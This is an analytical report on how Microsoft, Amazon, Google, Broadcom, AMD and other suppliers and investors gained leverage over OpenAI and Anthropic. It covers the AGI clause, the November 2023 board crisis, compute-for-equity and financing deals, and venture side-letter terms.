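When OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under those terms, the nonprofit could sell access to its current models while withholding artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the 2019 wording and later versions.

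Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could trigger the clause on its own by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft would then lose access to future models just as they became most valuable, and its own products would fall behind those of any company with a comparable model. Even without a declaration, the clause gave OpenAI some leverage over a much larger partner, because Microsoft had to allow for the possibility of one whenever the two companies negotiated.

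Microsoft could have hurt OpenAI in response to a declaration. It ran the computers that OpenAI needed to train and serve its models, OpenAI needed its consent for any restructuring, and it could have challenged a premature declaration in court. Both companies therefore had reason to treat the clause as a bargaining threat and avoid testing it.

The definition of AGI affected how strong OpenAI's threat was. OpenAI's public definition leaves a lot to the board's judgment. But Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

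That test protected Microsoft well, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access until the technology could earn Microsoft roughly its full capped return. It also made the clause much less useful for safety, since a model could be dangerous, or better than people at most work, without being able to earn $100 billion. The test reportedly depended on what a system could earn rather than what it had earned, so the two companies could still have disagreed about when OpenAI met it.

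Accounts of the trial disagree on when Microsoft gained rights to AGI itself. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer said the 2023 agreement already covered it. Piedmont Exedra dates those rights to the 2025 restructuring. The later date is more likely, because OpenAI's October 2025 announcement listed access to models built after AGI as a change.

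### Five days in November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, four of OpenAI's six directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They wanted Murati to be interim chief executive.

At noon on Friday, the board told Altman he was fired. Murati had called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier, and no one had consulted Microsoft. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. He resigned from the company that day, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

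On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. That amount would match the employees' pay and the shares they would give up.

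On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. He also said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Nadella was by then calling for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

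On Tuesday 21 November Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about possible new directors. GeekWire obtained an unredacted copy of their messages from the trial, which includes the names. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did.

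Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, too risky a choice for the board. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could do the same. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

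### What moved the board

None of Microsoft's formal rights helped it that week. It had no board seat, no right to advance notice and no say in who was chief executive. It could have vetoed a merger or dissolution of the business, but the directors needed only their own votes to dismiss Altman.

Microsoft's job offer mattered most. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, because it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with almost no employees while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, which had no duty to the mission. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he changed his position because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

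Microsoft's earlier contracts with OpenAI made its offer of jobs more credible. Microsoft already owned the computers a new team would have needed. Its licences also gave it access to much of OpenAI's technology, so the team might not have had to rebuild it. Most rivals could have offered jobs, but few could also have provided the computers and technology within days.

The employees had their own reasons to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, and they stood to lose money if the crisis ended a planned sale of their shares. Microsoft offered them jobs, but it could not have hired them away if they had wanted to stay.

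Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion of new directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but it was negotiating Altman's return with him, and he was unlikely to agree to a board that Microsoft, his largest backer, opposed. The messages support GeekWire's description of a "shadow veto" over candidates with ties to Google or Amazon, though the choice of Summers is evidence that Microsoft's influence had limits.

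### The observer seat

By the end of November, OpenAI reportedly planned to give Microsoft and other investors no seats on its enlarged board (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). Microsoft received a non-voting observer position instead.

A board observer would have given Microsoft more notice of ordinary board business, but probably not of another dismissal. In November 2023, the four directors who dismissed Altman kept their plan from him and Brockman, even though both were board members, and they could have met without an observer just as easily.

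Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, during antitrust scrutiny of its ties to OpenAI. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat but did not, which Meyer (2024) welcomed in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*. Microsoft lost little by leaving, because it still had its licences, its veto and its own engineers inside OpenAI.

Microsoft's part in Altman's return also drew the attention of the UK's competition authority, which opened its inquiry into the partnership soon afterwards. The inquiry took 15 months, and important terms of the partnership changed during it, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. That change made it easier to argue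 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

### What Microsoft got for its consent in 2025

Microsoft's veto right, which dated from 2019, became most valuable when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. SoftBank's conditional funding had a year-end deadline, so OpenAI had more to lose from a refusal with each month that passed without Microsoft's consent.

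Microsoft had known for years of plans to restructure OpenAI. The January 2026 court order cites documents from February 2022 in which Altman shared one such plan with Microsoft. One aim of the plan was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

The main financial question was how large a stake Microsoft should receive in exchange for its capped claims. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation probably helped Microsoft, because capped claims worth $50 billion, for instance, would equal a third of a company worth $150 billion but only a seventh of one worth $353 billion. The two sides signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 that set the stake at 32.5 percent, and later fundraising reduced it to about 27 percent.

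Under the final agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI on its own. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and even then Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI. Its rights to research would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

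OpenAI defines research here as the confidential methods it uses to develop models, including models meant only for internal use. The definition excludes model weights and architecture, so Microsoft's rights to those did not end with its research rights. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's newest methods and still run the models OpenAI has released.

OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

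Microsoft could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, and it used that power to secure a large stake, longer licences and future sales. The attorneys general, who also had power over the restructuring, used it to obtain conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control.

### The dispute over Amazon in 2026

Azure was still the only cloud on which OpenAI could offer its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. In February 2026, as part of a $50 billion deal with Amazon, OpenAI agreed to make Amazon the exclusive outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build AI agents.

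OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless OpenAI APIs" (quoted in Carey, 2026, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*). A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests. An agent platform usually keeps such a memory, so OpenAI and Amazon could argue that Frontier fell outside Microsoft's exclusive rights.

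Microsoft considered suing both companies. Its executives believed the plan would break the spirit of the contract, if not the letter, according to a Financial Times report that Slashdot (2026) relayed. That concession suggests the legal case was uncertain. A lawsuit could still have delayed Frontier and worried its customers. The companies were already trying to settle.

On 27 April they announced new terms, which Microsoft (2026) summarised in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*:

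| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | API products on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud for every product, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a fixed total |
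| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the fixed total at $38 billion. OpenAI now has to make the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. That reading is clearly right for the revenue share and the main licence. Microsoft's summary does not mention the research licence, so the expert panel may still have a role there.

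Microsoft could not keep OpenAI's products exclusive to its own cloud. In return, it no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off its income from OpenAI.

### Whether Microsoft ever pressed for caution

No public record shows Microsoft using its rights to delay a model, demand more testing or slow OpenAI's growth. In most of the documented cases, it pushed for faster sales. Murati's notes from 2022 describe a $100 million revenue target as the goal cited most often inside OpenAI that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before they would justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and told Altman that sooner was best.

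The November 2023 crisis is the most important case, because concerns about safety procedures were among the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement. Microsoft nevertheless prepared to hire OpenAI's staff within a day. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

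Nadella's position was reasonable for an investor that had put $13 billion into OpenAI and built its own products on the company's models. He also feared that OpenAI's researchers would leave for competitors, which might not have made anyone safer. But he was protecting the company's stability, which the directors had been willing to risk because they no longer trusted its chief executive.

A few contract terms could have encouraged caution. The 2019 agreement barred OpenAI from releasing the licensed model as open source for a year, and the companies did not announce until October 2025 that OpenAI could release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Keeping weights private makes misuse somewhat harder, but it also protected the exclusivity Microsoft had paid for. The 2025 agreement requires safety guardrails for models built after AGI, but the requirement is attached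 to Microsoft's licence and does not give Microsoft a right to stop OpenAI from building those models.

Microsoft had its best chance to slow OpenAI while it was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, because it could have built less capacity or made new capacity conditional on safety work. It had little financial reason to do so, since it would probably sell OpenAI less computing if OpenAI trained fewer models or delayed its products. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11 percent of the total and more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

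## Compute supplied in exchange for equity or debt

Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and, for years, its only cloud supplier. Anthropic spread those roles across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell it compute or chips and have also bought its shares or offered it loans. Deals of this sort at the three developers work in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | What the developer gives | Example |
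| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment with a purchase commitment | Cash at the start | Shares and a promise to buy compute | Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Tranches | Cash as it or the supplier meets targets | Shares or convertible notes | Google, Amazon and AMD with Anthropic |
| Supplier loan | More time to pay for chips | Interest, and possibly shares | Broadcom and Anthropic |
| Warrant | A right to buy the supplier's shares cheaply | Large orders | AMD and OpenAI |

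### Cash that returns as cloud purchases

In November 2025 Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic's Azure purchases were announced at $30 billion. Anthropic's prospectus gives a higher minimum for those purchases, $44.9 billion through May 2033, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). That is about nine times Microsoft's maximum investment.

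Microsoft buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic buys computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft spends part of that revenue on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in the same deal, so some of that investment returns to Nvidia as chip sales.

Shares can cost a compute supplier less than they cost a venture fund, because the supplier earns a margin when the developer spends the investment on its compute. If Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spent it all on Azure capacity that cost Microsoft $3 billion to provide, Microsoft would hold $5 billion of shares at a net cost of $3 billion. But if Anthropic would have bought the same capacity with other investors' money, Microsoft would have earned the $2 billion margin anyway, so the shares would effectively cost it the full $5 billion.

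Anthropic's three largest cloud suppliers had all invested far less than it has promised to spend with them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, gives the Google minimum from Anthropic's amended prospectus:

| Supplier | Invested before the listing | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $18 billion | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
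| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion committed in 2025 | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic owes these minimums even if it uses less capacity. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. If Anthropic's business shrinks, Amazon's stake loses value, but Amazon can still demand the minimum under its supply agreement.

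### Google's revenue targets

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Fortune. By the end of June, up to $20 billion of the conditional money remained. The other $10 billion probably went into the May funding round, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes that Amazon supplied $5 billion of that $15 billion and that Anthropic did not name the source of the rest.

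Anthropic can request the remaining money until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in some of its compute agreements with third parties and on its revenue over the preceding twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to that target. Anthropic says it has exceeded these undisclosed targets in the past.

Google bought $10 billion of shares in a private sale at the listing. This purchase reduced the conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic got half the money without having to meet the remaining conditions.

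### Amazon's capacity milestones

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $5 billion of Anthropic shares and provide up to $20 billion in later financing. Amazon then put $5 billion of that financing into the May round, leaving $15 billion. According to Zinner, Anthropic can draw the remainder in $5 billion steps as it meets milestones for computing capacity.

Amazon's own filing, as quoted by AllMind, instead suggests that Amazon has to meet the delivery milestones. It makes money available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", where "we" means Amazon. That wording is probably the better guide, though Anthropic may also have to order the capacity and be ready to use it. Amazon could hold back financing by building slowly, but that would also delay its own cloud sales. The arrangement expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

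Amazon also got a good price. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that it bought at a valuation of $350 billion, excluding the new money, when other investors had offered more than $800 billion. February's investors had paid the same price, since their $380 billion valuation included the $30 billion they put in. At $800 billion, Amazon's shares would have cost about $11.4 billion. The discount suggests that Amazon had considerable bargaining power, although Anthropic was also securing up to five gigawatts of capacity in the deal. (Developers measure large computing deals by the electrical power the equipment draws.)

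### AMD's payments for deployed chips

*AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AMD agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would run Claude on two gigawatts of AMD's processors. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027. AMD buys shares as delivery and deployment reach specified milestones.

AMD paid $2.5 billion early, in the private sale at the listing, and this counts toward its total commitment. It pays nothing more until Anthropic has met milestones worth $2.5 billion, and after that it owes at most another $2.5 billion. Zinner calculates that the Google and AMD purchases together turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash.

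### How Amazon holds 14.6 percent under a 12 percent limit

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing, although it had not waived the 12 percent limit on converting its financing into shares. The way the contract counts shares probably explains this.

Amazon held 1.92 billion shares after the listing, according to Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*. If that was 14.6 percent, Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares in all. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, reports that Amazon's convertible notes gave it a claim on 1.84 billion shares. Amazon's accounts valued its preferred stock at $92.5 billion, or about $56.40 a share, which implies another 1.64 billion. The holding therefore breaks down roughly like this:

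| Part of Amazon's holding | Shares |
| --- | --- |
| From preferred stock | 1.64 billion |
| From notes converted at the listing | 0.28 billion |
| **Total after the listing** | **1.92 billion (14.6%)** |
| From notes not yet converted | 1.56 billion |
| **Total if Amazon converts everything** | **3.48 billion (just under 24%)** |

The preferred stock alone was about 12.5 percent of the shares in existence after the listing. If the 12 percent limit was measured against that total, Amazon could not have converted any notes without a waiver.

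The limit is probably based on a larger total that includes shares people have a right to receive but do not yet own. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be exactly 12 percent of 16 billion. The existing shares plus those from Amazon's unconverted notes total 14.7 billion, and staff share awards could plausibly make up the rest. Alternatively, some of the notes may fall outside the limit.

Google can likewise waive its own limit of just under 15 percent. If a limit stops either company from receiving shares for new financing, Anthropic still gets the money, which stays outstanding as an interest-free loan.

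Amazon's older notes, from 2023 and 2024, are also interest-free. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the $83 offer price, each dollar lent became about $40 of stock for notes with the lower conversion price and about $16 for those with the higher one.

If Amazon does not convert a note, it can recover the loan by "set-off", which means deducting the amount due from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if a $2 billion loan falls due when Amazon owes Anthropic $3 billion, Amazon can pay $1 billion and treat the loan as settled, without suing or waiting for Anthropic to find the cash. But Amazon would normally prefer repayment to shares only if the stock fell below the conversion price, which is at least 94 percent below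 the offer price.

### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

Broadcom helps to design Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In March 2026 it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for equipment:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes Broadcom a fee each quarter.
2. Anthropic issues a note to Broadcom to cover some of the fee. Broadcom never hands over cash.
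3. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so later interest is charged on a larger amount.
4. Anthropic eventually repays the debt, unless it converts into Anthropic shares.

Broadcom is to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Broadcom can also bring in another company to provide the financing.

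Interest is 9 percent a year on notes issued in normal conditions and 13 percent on notes issued during a "Breach Period", as Rijo found in the exhibits. With quarterly compounding, the debt grows as follows:

amount owed = amount borrowed × (1 + annual rate ÷ 4)^(4 × years)

For $1 billion of notes, that gives:

| Time since issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
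| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes at the end of every quarter for five years, all at 9 percent, it would use the full $42 billion and owe about $52 billion at the end. The five-year period is an illustration based on the length of the lease, and the notes may fall due sooner or later. The rate on each note depends on conditions when Anthropic issues it, so a breach would raise the rate on new notes but apparently not on older ones.

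The 9 percent rate on the Broadcom notes is high compared with what other lenders have charged. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a separate chip financing in which investors accepted 8.5 percent on the riskiest debt. Anthropic therefore has good reason to treat the notes as a reserve. It did not expect to issue any before its listing, which raised about $117 billion after costs.

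The default terms could matter more than the interest. In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. It warned that some missed payments or other failures could make a large part of the lease due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay. Anthropic could lose access to this credit when it most needed it.

### Companies formed to own the chips

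Anthropic also leases chips from companies that outside investors finance. Epoch AI describes a deal in which a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's rent repays them.

Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. These lenders charge 5.75 percent on most of their money, compared with 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Some of that difference is because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

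In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a similar $63 billion transaction. A new vehicle will buy Broadcom's processors and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will again provide support for the lenders with first claim on the assets.

xAI used this kind of financing before it joined SpaceX. Valor Equity Partners, one of xAI's shareholders, managed a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure, which bought Nvidia chips and leased them to an xAI subsidiary. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo said its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase. Nvidia invested in the fund as well, so it helped to pay for its own chips.

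A fund that owns the chips a developer rents can have power over the developer without a board seat. If the developer stops paying, the fund can usually take the chips back, a right that shareholders don't have. How freely Valor's fund could have done this depends on default terms that are not public. Valor might also have been reluctant to repossess the chips because its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a former Tesla director and a longtime associate of Musk.

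### Warrants and OpenAI's chip deals

In most of these deals the supplier gets equity in the developer, but AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy equity in AMD. In October 2025 it issued OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They cover up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

OpenAI committed to six gigawatts of AMD's chips in exchange for warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, as the technology journalist Luke James reported. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price rises, with a price target of $600 for the last stage. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them.

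AMD's warrants give OpenAI a large financial reason to keep buying AMD chips, even when it might otherwise slow its expansion or prefer another chip. OpenAI could also sell the AMD shares and use the money to pay for chips. The warrants do not give AMD a vote at OpenAI or any say over its models.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI brought at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. The plan did not go ahead in that form. Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026.

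Data-centre companies have also granted rights to buy their shares. Google guaranteed part of the rent at Lake Mariner, where another company rents capacity for Anthropic, and received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Cape Fear Advisors also found a warrant from one of Anthropic's lessors, valued at $1.128 billion, in filings that do not name the lessor. Anthropic probably holds that warrant, which would give it a financial interest in a supplier's success too.

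### Why the terms reward speed

None of the known terms pays a developer for caution, and several make delay expensive. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month. It would still owe most of that money if it held back a model for more testing.

Revenue targets create pressure only when a company is close to missing them. Suppose Google's target were $60 billion over twelve months and Anthropic were on course for $66 billion. A delayed release that cost $4 billion in sales would not affect the funding, but one that cost $8 billion would let Google defer the funding. Because the test covers a full year, a short interruption matters less than it would under a quarterly target.

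Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports a similar condition in Broadcom's supply arrangement, under which Anthropic's use of the added capacity depends on its continued commercial success. Under AMD's milestones, Anthropic receives the money only as it deploys more chips.

In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers for 18 days. No supplier is known to have withheld money or declared a default as a result. The interruption was short and Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, so it was only a mild test of the contracts.

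The listing also reduced the pressure from conditional funding. The $117 billion Anthropic raised would cover almost 20 months of payments at the average rate above, even without revenue, so losing Google's remaining $10 billion would do little immediate harm. The long-term commitments are harder to escape because they total roughly $900 billion.

### How much hold each supplier has

A supplier has less power over Anthropic if losing its business would badly hurt the supplier too. Cape Fear Advisors compared the annual value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue:

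| Supplier | Anthropic's annual commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

By this measure, Amazon could most easily do without Anthropic as a customer. But at the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it. If Amazon used the supply contract to damage Anthropic, it could lose more on its investment than it gained in negotiations.

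SpaceX has no known shareholding in Anthropic to restrain it, and its contracts are easier to end. After absorbing xAI, SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic through its SpaceXAI subsidiary. The agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX could give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX could therefore disrupt a competitor without owning any of it, although it would also lose a very large customer.

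Anthropic can use Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's processors and soon AMD's, so no one company can cut off all its compute, which Microsoft could once have done to OpenAI. The suppliers also compete to provide financing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was "having to follow suit" after Nvidia used its own finances to support chip sales.

Anthropic's compute suppliers are partly tied to one another. Broadcom's leased systems use chips designed with Google, and Google also guarantees rent at data centres that Anthropic uses. Minimum payments make it costly to move work elsewhere. Some new capacity may arrive late or not at all, and another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments depend on suppliers' own financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated.

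The cloud companies' marketplaces also brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A dispute with a cloud company could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales as well as its computing capacity.

Anthropic's filings do not show that any supplier has used these powers to pressure the company. The prospectus lists as a risk the "potential conflicts of interest" created by Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier, which could affect Anthropic's access to compute. Informal pressure might not appear in a prospectus. Microsoft's private objections to possible OpenAI directors became public only because of a lawsuit, and no comparable messages between Anthropic and its suppliers have come out.

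## Side letters on information, exclusivity and other private terms

Amazon, Google and Broadcom each negotiated long financing contracts with Anthropic. A venture fund that wants its own terms usually gets them in a side letter, a much shorter document that it signs with the company alongside the agreements that everyone in the round signs. Many side letters are routine. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *GC Primer Venture Financing Process Part IV Negotiating Terms and Transaction Documents* (2025) lists them among the documents that the parties negotiate by custom or at an investor's request.

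### Why an investor wants its own letter

One common side letter, the management rights letter, exists because of pension law. When a US pension plan invests in a venture fund, federal rules can treat everything the fund owns as pension assets. The fund would then have to hold those assets in trust and avoid certain transactions. Startup Company Lawyer's *What is a management rights letter* (2007) explains that a fund is exempt if it qualifies as a "venture capital operating company", which requires management rights in the companies it backs. The NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) is the usual starting text.

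A management rights letter gives a fund little control over a company. The fund can inspect the books, sometimes attend board meetings, and advise the managers, who have to hear the advice but can ignore it. According to Wyrick Robbins' *What is a Management Rights Letter?*, founders are often surprised to receive one because they think they have already negotiated these points.

Other letters reflect bargaining power. A large investor might want more frequent reports, a board observer, or rights that other investors cannot waive on its behalf. Under the NVCA's 2025 investors' rights agreement, the company and the holders of a majority of the larger investors' shares can together waive the information rights of all the larger investors. They cannot waive a term that names a particular investor unless that investor agrees. A side letter gives similar protection, because changing a contract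 between two parties normally takes the consent of both.

### Financial reports and inspection

The NVCA's form gives information rights only to investors who hold more than a set number of shares:

| Right | What the company provides |
| --- | --- |
| Annual accounts | Within 180 days of the end of the year |
| Quarterly accounts and a count of all shares | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter |
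| Monthly accounts (optional) | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| Budget | The version the board has approved |
| Inspection | Access to premises, books and senior staff, at the investor's expense |

These reports cover the company's finances. Morrison Foerster's *Ask a MoFo Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* describes their purpose as letting investors judge how their investment is doing and guide the company where necessary. An investor who wanted the results of a dangerous-capability test could ask for them under the inspection right, but the company can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. A side letter could promise access to such results, but no published side letter from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI does.

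### The right to join later rounds

New share sales shrink everyone's percentage, so investors ask for the right to buy enough of each new round to keep theirs. The NVCA's form calculates the entitlement as:

shares the investor may buy = new shares × (investor's shares ÷ all existing shares)

The calculation treats all convertible holdings as already converted. An investor with 2 of a company's 100 shares may buy 0.2 of the next 10 issued, which would leave it with 2.2 of 110 shares, still 2 percent. If it buys none, its stake falls to 1.8 percent.

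At a frontier developer, few funds could afford to use this right in full. Keeping a 2 percent stake through Anthropic's $65 billion Series H would have cost $1.3 billion. The form lets a fund share its entitlement with affiliates and its own investors, but under an optional clause, any holder who fails to buy its full share permanently loses the right.

Investors can also lose the right more easily than it seems. The NVCA notes that companies often allocate new shares by negotiation while the holders waive their formal entitlements, though having the entitlement strengthens an investor's position in that negotiation. A fund that holds 60 percent of the larger investors' shares, for example, can agree with the company to waive the right for all of them and then buy a large part of the round itself. Under optional wording in the form, if that fund buys half of what it was entitled to, the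 company must offer the other large investors half of their entitlements as well.

### Equal treatment

An investor can ask for a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles it to any better terms the company gives another investor. Ezel's *Investor Side Letter Agreement*, a commercial template, warns that such a clause may oblige the company to disclose its other side letters. Without that disclosure, the investor might never learn that another investor had received better terms.

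A most-favored-nation clause makes each concession to an investor more burdensome for the company. If ten investors hold the clause and the company promises monthly reports to an eleventh, it may have to offer the same reports to the other ten. A developer whose investors want more shares than it is selling has strong reason to refuse the clause.

### How a side letter binds

A side letter is an ordinary contract, so the investor who signed it can sue the company for breaking it and other investors generally cannot. If the company stops sending the promised reports, a court order to send them would probably be more useful than damages, since the investor would struggle to show how much money it lost by not receiving them.

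A side agreement has to be in writing to be safe. The NVCA's form cancels other written and oral agreements between the parties on the same subjects, except side letters. That exception would not normally cover an executive's spoken assurance to an investor.

A side letter cannot override the charter. If a letter promises an investor two votes per share but the charter gives one, the company must count one. The letter also does not bind shareholders who did not sign it. Delaware's 2024 amendment allows a side letter to contain a veto that does not conflict with the charter.

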